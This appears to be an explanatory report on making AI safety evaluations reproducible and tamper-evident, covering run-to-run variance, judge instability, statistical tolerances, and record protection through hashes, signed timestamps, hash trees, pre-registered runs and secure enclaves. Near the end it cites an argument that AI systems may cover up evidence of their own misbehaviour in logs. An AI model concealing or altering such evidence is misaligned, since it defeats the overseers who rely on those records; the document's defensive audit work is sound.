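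Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. None of the reports gave example questions, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or the specific results that would have disproved its conclusions.

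Individual tests scored lower than this combined best. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. The highest counts for any single test were 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. The test's designers later ran a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Anyone who saw only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but not how that choice might affect the result. The test's designers began recommending the harder format only after OpenAI had published its report.

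All three graders had helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. The graders reduced the risk of bias by having two people score most tests independently and by showing the results to the companies. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so other reports from spring 2025 were probably worse. The scores don't show what developers publish now or what they keep in private files. A developer that kept a full record could have met most of the criteria its report missed by copying from that record.

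### Which documents call for each part

Only the EU AI Act entries in this table are law, and the high-risk rules in Article 9 and Annex IV do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Laboratories that seek accreditation must meet ISO/IEC 17025. The other documents are voluntary guidance, codes or proposals.

| Part of the record | Documents that call for it |
|---|---|
| Model version | EU AI Act, Annex IV (version of the system); ISO/IEC 17025 (clear identification of the item); AI Verify (version deployed); NAAIMES; STREAM |
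| Instructions and prompts | NAAIMES (prompt templates); STREAM (techniques used) |
| Scaffold, tools and permissions | IMDA's agent framework (delegated authority and version control); Kalkar and colleagues (components and controls) |
| Filters and other safeguards | NAAIMES; STREAM; Kalkar and colleagues |
| Retrieval data | Kalkar and colleagues (the service's data) |
| Sampling settings and provider | NAAIMES |
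| Test set | EU AI Act, Annex IV (test data); AI Verify (backups of test cases); NAAIMES (version number); STREAM (size, format and an example) |
| Judge model and prompt | NAAIMES (judge logs and scoring settings); STREAM (identity, example prompt and agreement with other graders) |
| Software environment | NAAIMES (code version); Radanliev and colleagues (full list of components) |
| Plan and pass mark | EU AI Act, Article 9 (thresholds set in advance); IMDA's Starter Kit; NAAIMES; STREAM (whether set before or after the test); Brundage and colleagues |
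| Transcripts | EU AI Act, Annex IV ("test logs", undefined); EU Code of Practice (at least five random samples per evaluation); NAAIMES (full logs) |
| Scores and uncertainty | EU AI Act, Annex IV and Article 53 (results); EU Code of Practice (results); NAAIMES; STREAM |
| Errors, exclusions and overrides | ISO/IEC 17025 (deviations, and both versions of an amended record); NAAIMES (problems found and how evaluators handled them) |
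| Every attempt | NAAIMES (discarded settings and the purpose of each run); STREAM (number of runs) |
| Names and dates | EU AI Act, Annex IV (dated and signed reports); ISO/IEC 17025 (who did the work and who checked it) |

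## Checking whether a repeated test agrees with the first

The insurer gives its March record to an outside team, which repeats the 100 attempts on the same version of the assistant. This time the assistant refuses 96 of them instead of 98. Whether the second run confirms the first depends on which standard of agreement the two teams use:

- identical outputs, meaning the same answers word for word;
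- scores within a tolerance, meaning a gap no larger than a limit the teams set in advance;
- the same conclusion, meaning that both runs pass or both fail.

With a pass mark of 95, the two runs meet the third standard and may meet the second. Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Scores of 95 and 94 are one point apart but lead to opposite conclusions, while 95 and 100 are five points apart and both pass.

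### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this theory. The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token depends on the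 ones before it, so small differences like this lead to more differences later.

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, because adding 0.1 to such a large number rounds back to the large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. A server usually processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model ranks first. The assistant's answer to an attack can therefore depend on how many other people are using the developer's servers at the time.

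Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers, the first rewritten version took 55, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another program for running models, built on this work.

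Only the party running the model can apply the remedy, so the insurer would have to ask the developer to do it. A team that runs a model itself should also record the type of graphics processor and the version of the serving software, because changing either can affect how numbers are rounded.

### Judges, limits and scaffolds

A judge model can give different scores to identical answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of saved answers ten times at temperature zero. Its verdict varied between runs for ten of the pairs, though the overall winner never changed. Judges vary more at higher temperatures. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judges at temperature 1 reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average.

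A judge can also be consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 15 judge models. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B matched its earlier verdicts more closely than any other judge, but it changed 18.9% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Repeating the test with the answers in the same order would not reveal this fault.

The wording of the judge's instructions can affect the score much more than chance does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions and had it score six models' responses to 400 harmful requests. The wording alone changed the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points. Even rewordings meant to be superficial changed it by up to 20.1 points. An outside team that paraphrases the insurer's judge instructions instead of using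 the saved file could get a very different score from the same responses.

For agents, the computer running the test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on the same coding tasks under six limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of the tasks to fail under the strictest limits but only 0.5% without limits, and the score was 6 points higher without limits.

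Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the limits to three times the recommended level prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, so the test became easier. Anthropic recommends being suspicious of gaps of less than 3 points between agents unless their test setups match.

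Time limits can have a similar effect. Anthropic suspects that scores also vary with the time of day because hosted models respond more slowly when demand is high, but it has not measured this. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark in that experiment, have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, memory and processor limits, and they report fewer timeouts and errors.

Changing the scaffold or the test set can move a score even further. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of a set of programming tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, and fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. If a repeated test differs from the first by 10 or 20 points, the teams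 should compare their manifests before attributing the difference to chance or the model.

### How much agents vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured how much results vary when the setup stays the same. They ran 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

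Setting the temperature to zero did not make repeated runs agree. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature zero also cut one model's score with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who lowers the temperature to get steadier results may therefore be testing a weaker system than the one customers use.

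Some newer agents vary much less between runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 1.8 points. The agent got the same score every time on 48 tasks, 42 of which it fully solved in every run and six of which it never fully solved, so chance had little effect on the results. The same agent might vary more on a set with more tasks at the edge of its ability.

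An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* (2026), the scores from five runs of one agent had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, but the agent passed 16 of the 32 scenarios in some runs and failed them in others. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) also reports much larger variation on individual tasks than in overall scores. The two teams testing the insurer's assistant should therefore compare which attacks succeeded as well as how many. If the assistant leaked details in cases 12 and 40 in the March run and in four other cases in the second run, at least six attacks can work.

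Unfinished runs need the same attention. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of the setup and task combinations it tested finished in some runs but not in others. A team that averages only the finished runs may get a higher score because the agent abandoned the hardest tasks.

For a privacy claim, the average may be the wrong measure, since an attacker can try again. Bjarnason and colleagues report that one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The insurer needs the equivalent of the 15.5% figure, which is the share of attacks that its assistant refuses every time. If each attack had an independent 2% chance of success on each try, about 10% of the attacks would succeed at least once in five tries. Real attacks probably differ in strength, so the insurer would have to measure the share by running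 each case several times.

### What an auditor can reasonably ask for

| System | Identical outputs | Scores within a tolerance | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Only if the developer keeps the version fixed and prevents batch size from affecting answers | Yes, if the version is the same | Yes, unless the score is close to the pass mark |
| Open-weight model (one with public files) | Yes, if both teams use the same files, settings, software and hardware, with the batch-size remedy | Yes | Yes, unless the score is close to the pass mark |
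| Agent | Rarely, since the model and everything it acts on would have to respond identically | Yes, for averages over several runs with the same scaffold and limits | Yes, with the number of runs that passed |

For the insurer's hosted assistant, an auditor can reasonably ask for scores within a tolerance of the original scores. For an open-weight model, the auditor can ask for identical answers to a sample of the prompts. A mismatch would suggest that the manifest is wrong or incomplete. This check works only if the first team used the batch-size remedy in the original test, because it can't apply the remedy to old answers.

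For any system scored by a fixed rule, such as a program that searches for the invented customers' policy numbers, an auditor can ask for the scoring to be run again on the saved transcripts. The score must be exactly the same. This checks the scoring without involving the assistant.

### Working out whether two scores agree

Consider a larger test in which a system answers 390 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 78%. If the questions are a random sample of those it could face, and the outcomes are independent, the 95% margin of error is

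1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 0.036,

or about 3.6 points either way. If a second team draws its own 500 questions, its score has a similar margin. The margin for the difference between the two scores is √2 times as large, or about 5.1 points. A second score of 75% would therefore be no surprise, even if the system hadn't changed.

That calculation allows for two kinds of random variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. If the second team reuses the original questions, much of the data noise cancels out because a hard question is hard in both runs. A real change could then fall within a tolerance of 5.1 points and be missed.

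A paired comparison avoids this by looking at how the result for each question changed. If *b* questions went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, out of *n* questions, the approximate 95% margin for the change in score is

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

In both of the following examples, the score falls from 78% to 75%.

| Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Change in score | 95% margin |
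|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | −3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 90 | 75 | −3.0 points | 5.0 points |

In the first example, the fall is larger than the margin, so something has probably changed. In the second, many answers changed in both directions, so the fall could easily be due to chance. The two overall scores are not enough to tell these cases apart, which is another reason to keep the result for every question.

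Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to show how much paired comparisons help. If two models each solve about half the problems, their scores must differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison can rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

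IMDA suggests calculating a confidence interval across several runs of a test. If the runs use the same questions, this interval covers only prediction noise, the variation in an assistant's answers to the same question. An assistant that gave the same answers in every run would have an interval of zero width, but its score could still change if it were tested on 100 new attacks.

Repeated runs are, however, a good basis for a tolerance when the second team will use the same questions. Suppose the first team runs its test five times and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If scores vary in the usual bell-shaped way, a sixth run of the unchanged system should fall within

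2.78 × 1.0 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 3.0

points of the average 95% of the time. The factor of 2.78 is larger than 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With ten runs and the same standard deviation, the tolerance would be about 2.4 points.

If a test's results vary widely from run to run, the tolerance will be wide too, and almost any second result will fall within it. The teams should therefore also agree in advance on the largest tolerance they will accept. Detecting small changes can take many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in their experiment, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

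If a company doesn't have the resources to repeat the whole test, IMDA suggests repeating a subset, such as the prompts that produced borderline answers. This is a good way to look for failures, but borderline cases probably vary more between runs than the rest. To set a tolerance for the whole test, the company should repeat a representative sample instead.

### When the score is close to the pass mark

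Two honestly conducted tests of an unchanged system can give opposite results. Suppose an assistant must refuse at least 95 of 100 attacks to pass, and its true refusal rate is 96%. If the outcomes are independent, it passes a single run about 79% of the time, so two runs disagree about a third of the time. If its true rate is 99%, it passes almost every run. When the true rate may be close to the pass mark, a failed second run is weak evidence that the first record was wrong.

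In the insurer's March test, the assistant got the required score, with 2 failures in 100 independent attempts. But the 95% upper bound on its failure rate was about 6.2%, so the test didn't show with 95% confidence that its true refusal rate was at least 95%. With only one failure, the upper bound would have been about 4.7%, low enough to show this.

The insurer could avoid this ambiguity by applying its threshold to the upper bound instead of the raw score. Passing would then require more test cases or fewer failures, but a second team would be less likely to overturn the result.

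### What a test with no failures can prove

If a system fails at a rate *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer when there are more than about 30 prompts. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one, but says there is no "magic number". The table shows what a clean result would prove at each of these sizes.

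| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |

These sizes are enough to find common faults but not to show that failures are rare. Even after 200 refusals in a row, the insurer's assistant might still leak details in 15 of every 1,000 similar attacks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the insurer would need 299 prompts without a failure, or 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

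The prompts also have to be independent. If the insurer writes 20 attacks and rewords each ten times, it has 200 prompts but may learn little more than it would from 20. Running 50 prompts four times produces 200 answers but doesn't test any new attacks.

A similar calculation shows why the Starter Kit's estimate of 10,000 prompts for catching rare failures is too low. To have a probability *C* of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

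*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *f*)

prompts. For a failure rate of 0.01%, that is about 92,000 at the Starter Kit's confidence level of 99.99%, and even 95% confidence would take about 30,000.

IMDA refers readers to the main report on its Global AI Assurance Pilot. In that report, AI Verify Foundation published the figure of 10,000 in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI, who didn't explain how he got it. He may have reasoned that a system with a failure rate of 0.01% would fail once, on average, in 10,000 prompts. But a tester running that many prompts would still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The true rate would have to be at least about 0.09%, roughly nine times higher, for the tester to have 99.99% confidence of seeing one.

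Few companies test on this scale. AI Verify Foundation reports that most testers in the pilot used a few hundred cases, although two used tens or hundreds of thousands. A company that ran 92,000 prompts would also need a very accurate judge. At a failure rate of 0.01%, it should expect about nine real failures. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000 would add about 92 false alarms, so someone would have to read roughly 100 transcripts to find the nine real failures.

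## Protecting the record from alteration, loss and leaks

Comparing two runs makes sense only if the first record still holds what the first team wrote. An engineer who wants a better result can open the March log and change 94 to 98 in a few seconds, and a careless colleague can delete the whole folder. The insurer needs a different safeguard for each kind of damage:

| What can go wrong | Example | Main safeguard |
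|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a result | A leak in case 12 becomes a refusal | A hash or signed log that an outsider holds |
| A failed run goes unreported | The insurer runs the test three times and reports the best score | Registering each run before it starts |
| Files disappear | The only copy is on a former employee's laptop | Copies in separate places, with practice restores |
| Test questions leak | The developer trains a model on the insurer's attacks | Reserve questions, encryption, secure hardware |
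| Personal data gets out | Transcripts contain real customers' details | Invented customers, limited access, deletion dates |

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. Even a tiny change to the file gives an unrelated hash. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the insurer gives a client the hash of its log in March, the client can hash the log it receives in June and check whether the two hashes match.

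The hash has to be stored where the person who might edit the file can't change it. If the same person can change both, the hash protects only against accidents such as a damaged disk. A hash also doesn't describe what is in the file. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that someone who checks the hash of secret software learns only that software with that hash is running.

A digital signature also identifies who vouches for the file. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The insurer could still edit its log and sign the new version, so a client should prefer the testing firm's signature to the insurer's.

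The client also needs evidence that the public key belongs to the firm, and a way to find out if someone has stolen the private key. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a paper on audit evidence for AI, uses the software signing service Sigstore to argue that signatures become useful in practice only alongside verified identities, trusted authorities and public records that others can monitor.

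A signature alone doesn't prove when someone made a file, because the signer controls the clock. A trusted timestamp helps with this:

1. The insurer hashes the file and sends only the hash to a timestamping service.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the two together.
3. An auditor later hashes the file again and checks the service's signature.

The timestamping service receives only the file's hash, not the file itself. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, uses RFC 3161, the standard timestamping protocol. The goal is to move to "qualified" timestamps from approved European providers, because EU law presumes that data with such a timestamp is intact. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft internet specification, instead puts the hash in Bitcoin's public ledger, which no single authority controls.

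A timestamp proves only that a record existed by a given time. If the insurer timestamps its plan at 08:30 on 10 March, it can prove that the pass mark of 95 existed by then, but not that the test started afterwards. To check the order, the auditor could ask the developer when the calls began.

On its vulnerability disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) publishes a hash of the details of each software flaw that its Claude models have found and that it has reported or plans to report. It had listed 7,349 hashes by 2 November. But the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outside timestamp would give readers a date that doesn't depend on those records.

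### Logs that only grow

A hash of a finished file is no help if someone edits the log halfway through a long run. A hash chain protects the entries as they arrive. The software hashes each new entry together with the hash before it. In symbols,

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ means joining the two end to end. If someone changes case 12, its hash changes and so does every later one. An auditor who already has the original final hash will notice.

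Without that final hash, the auditor may not notice that the log has been changed. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for logging AI-assisted work, provides "tamper-evidence, not tamper-resistance". Anyone who controls the storage can alter an entry and recompute the whole chain, which takes a fraction of a second for 100 entries. Someone could also delete the last few entries, and the shorter chain would still look valid. The insurer should therefore send the latest hash to its tester or to a timestamping service at the end of each run, and more often during a long one.

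In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. Many storage services have a setting for this, but an administrator may be able to switch it off. Hashes of the log held outside the company would reveal whether old entries were then changed or removed.

Chains are cumbersome for large logs. To prove that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million, a testing firm would have to supply about a million hashes, or more than 30 megabytes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, needs far less. Suppose the firm has 1,048,576 transcripts:

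1. Its software hashes every transcript.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
3. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. That takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.
4. The firm publishes the root or gets it timestamped.

To prove that one transcript is in the tree, the firm supplies the transcript and 20 neighbouring hashes, one from each round. The auditor hashes the transcript, joins the result to the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the final hash equals the published root, the transcript was in the tree. The 20 hashes take up 640 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and a tree twice as large would need only one more hash.

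Hash trees make spot checks much more convincing. The insurer publishes the root of its tree before the auditor picks ten of the 100 case numbers at random. The insurer then can't alter those ten transcripts without being detected, and it doesn't have to show the other 90.

Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, uses trees of this kind. *Right to History* (2026) explains that Certificate Transparency also provides consistency proofs, which show that a log has not forked into two histories. The operator uses a few hashes to prove that today's log begins with everything in last month's. Readers still have to compare roots with one another, since a dishonest operator could keep one log for the client and another for the auditor.

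### Runs that nobody logged

These measures protect an entry only after someone has written it. If the insurer enters the wrong model version, the hash will protect that error too. The best check on an entry is a separate record made by someone else. For example, the developer's usage records should show the same number of calls, at the same times, as the insurer's log.

Missing runs are harder to find. Imamura warns that a developer can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, even when each certificate is genuine. A certificate confirms only the result of one audit, and an earlier audit might have failed.

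Anthropic's list of software flaws had a gap of this kind. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, noticed that the list left out CVE-2026-4747, the one flaw Anthropic had publicly identified when it announced the work. The November version of Anthropic's dashboard includes the flaw, and the omission may have been an innocent delay. VulnCheck found the gap only because the flaw was already public, since the hashes on the list did not show that anything was missing.

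Registering runs in advance is a partial remedy:

1. Before each run, the insurer sends the hash of its manifest and plan to the testing firm.
2. The firm issues a run number and only then releases the final test cases.
3. The insurer closes every numbered run with a result or a reason for stopping.
4. The auditor looks for numbers without a result.

The order of the first two steps matters because an insurer that already had the test cases could keep running the test privately until it got a good score, then register that run. The insurer can still test the assistant on its own cases, but if it doesn't change the assistant, this doesn't improve the chance of passing the registered run.

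The client can close another gap by setting the audit's rules itself. Imamura recommends that whoever relies on an audit prescribe its configuration rather than accept whatever result the developer offers. In the insurer's case, the client's contract could name the test set and specify that the first completed run counts.

It is safer still for the testing firm to make the calls from its own account and hold the log. The insurer then could not hide a failed run unless the firm helped it. Holding the log also gives the firm some power over the insurer, so the insurer should keep a copy and the latest hash.

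### Publishing a redacted report

A developer may want to publish a safety report without the paragraphs that describe an unfixed weakness. It can hash the full report and print the hash in the public version. A regulator who later obtains the full text can then check that the developer hasn't rewritten it. But a single hash doesn't let ordinary readers check that the paragraphs they can see came from the same document. A tree does:

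1. The developer splits the report into paragraphs and attaches a long random value to each.
2. It hashes each paragraph with its random value, builds a tree and gets the root timestamped.
3. It publishes the visible paragraphs with their random values, and only the hashes of the hidden ones.
4. Readers recompute the root. If it matches, the visible text belongs to the original report, and readers can see where paragraphs are missing and how many.
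5. The developer can later reveal one hidden paragraph and its random value, to a regulator or to everyone, without revealing the others.

The random values prevent readers from recovering hidden text by guessing. If a hidden paragraph consisted only of the sentence "The model solved 63 of 100 tasks." and had no random value, a reader who guessed the wording could hash the sentence with each of the 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

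According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each hashed file includes the affected project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings known at the time. When the disclosure period ends, readers can download the file and check its hash. If the outside security firm has since changed its rating, the dashboard shows the new rating, marked as revised, beside the old one. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, its hash and date stay on the list.

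A hash can't show that a redaction was justified, so readers still need a reviewer such as METR to say whether the hidden material affects the conclusions. But it does prevent a developer from secretly changing a redacted paragraph to look better after an accident.

### Running audits inside secure hardware

Evaluators also need to keep the test itself secret. Every attack that the insurer sends to a hosted model reaches the developer as readable text. The developer may have promised not to store it, but the insurer can't check. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. An evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own computers, but few developers will hand over a valuable model.

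A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that neither side can look into. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also hashes the software inside the enclave and signs the hash, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. Each side compares the hash with the one it expects before sending any data.

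Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, the auditing institute AVERI and OpenMined, tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI supplied questions from the private part of the AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content. The method has these steps:

1. One party starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
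2. Both parties check the attestation.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may see a version with parts hidden, if a program has confirmed that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test once both parties have approved, and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

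The Gemini test fell short of this in the fourth step. Google's code relied on proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect or check all of the code. The test is still a large advance on the 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's institute, which used GPT-2, an old and tiny model, and five rows of test data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that puts hashes of the model, test code and test data in one attestation with the score, and publishes the attestation in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, each answer comes with proof that the audited model produced it. If the insurer's developer had offered this, anyone could have checked in April whether the model was still the one from March.

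The prototype was expensive because it ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. It was also about 110 times slower.

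Newer graphics processors have their own confidential mode, which has removed most of this slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100, the type of processor in the Gemini test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on the newer B200. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed and assumed the mode was secure.

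| Study | Hardware | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ordinary processors in an Amazon enclave | 2.2 times the price of similar processors without the enclave |
| Chrapek and Copik | Nvidia H100 | 4–8% less output per second, and a smaller loss with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nvidia B200 | About 1–3% less with a good configuration, 30–40% with standard software settings |

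The processing required is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort.

Both sides still have to trust several companies. The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, or if the chip manufacturer and the cloud company work together against a user. In the Gemini test, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. An evaluator worried mainly about Google would be better protected if another company ran the cloud.

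Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to break in. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers read protected data by attaching a device to a server's memory. AMD plans no fix because it never promised protection against physical attacks. The Gemini test used an Intel processor, but the general lesson is that the machine should be in a building that neither party controls.

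Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a forged result harder to pass off, but it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one enclave is enough to expose the model or the questions.

A zero-knowledge proof could replace some of this trust by proving that a particular model produced a result, without revealing the model. But according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such proofs are far too slow for models with tens of billions of parameters.

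The insurer probably doesn't need an enclave. It can easily rewrite its attacks, so the fresh cases it sets aside for the final test should be enough.

### Who may write, read and delete

Most tampering requires only a password that gives one person too much access, not cryptographic skill. The insurer should divide the work so that nobody can both produce a bad result and remove it. The engineers who built the privacy filter may run the test, but their accounts should only be able to add to the log. Someone outside the product team should control the storage, and a second person should approve every deletion. If the insurer is too small for this, the testing firm can hold a second copy of the log.

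*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for METR, argues that the tools that record and display AI outputs should count as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Backups protect against loss only if they don't share a weakness with the original. Two copies in one cloud account will both be lost if someone closes the account. At least once a year, the insurer should restore a record from backup, check its hashes and open a few transcripts. It also needs a spare copy of any decryption key, since an encrypted file can't be read without its key. For logs in an unusual format, it should store the program that reads them.

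### How long to keep the files

Some laws require certain records to be kept for five or ten years, but they don't cover the insurer's assistant, so the insurer has to choose its own period. The period should start when the tested version leaves service. If it started with the test, it could end before a customer discovered in 2028 that the assistant had leaked a policy number in 2026. A reasonable rule is to keep the record while the version is in use and then for as long as a customer could still sue. If a complaint arrives, the insurer should suspend deletion of everything connected with it.

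Privacy law can conflict with the need to keep records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased, with exceptions such as data needed for a legal claim. The easiest solution is to test with invented customers, because no real person can ask for that data to be erased. Logs of real conversations are more difficult to keep, because if a transcript includes a customer's medical history, the insurer may have to delete it even though the auditor would like to see it.

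In a hash tree, the insurer can delete one transcript and leave its hash in place, so the proofs for all the others still work. However, someone may be able to recover a short entry from its hash by guessing. If the deleted entry contained only an eight-digit policy number, an ordinary computer could try all 100 million possibilities in about a minute. The random values used for redacted reports prevent this too. The insurer hashes each transcript with a different secret random value and destroys that value when it deletes the transcript, so nobody can then test guesses against the hash.

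Kroehl (2026), whose company MolTrust runs a verification service for AI agents, argues in *Trust Without Trusting* that commitments of this kind can reconcile permanent verification with the right to erasure. A data-protection authority might not agree that the hash left after deletion is harmless in every case. *Mandato* applies the idea from the start by storing only hashes of sensitive details in the main log, so the details can be kept for less time than the log.

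When the insurer deletes a transcript, it should keep the case number and the score, and record who deleted the transcript, when and why. An auditor can no longer check that score but can count the missing transcripts. The overall result barely depends on 3 deleted transcripts out of 100, but if the insurer has deleted 30, including most of the failures, the auditor should ask for a new test.

### Storing dangerous test material

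Tests for chemical, biological or cyber dangers create files that could help an attacker. Even when the questions are harmless, the transcript of a successful test shows the model using a dangerous ability. The developer should encrypt these transcripts, store them apart from the rest of the record, and keep a log of everyone who opens them. The main record needs only the score, the hash of the transcript and the name of the person who can grant access. In the Gemini test, AVERI alone encrypted and decrypted the prompts and answers, and its own staff judged them.

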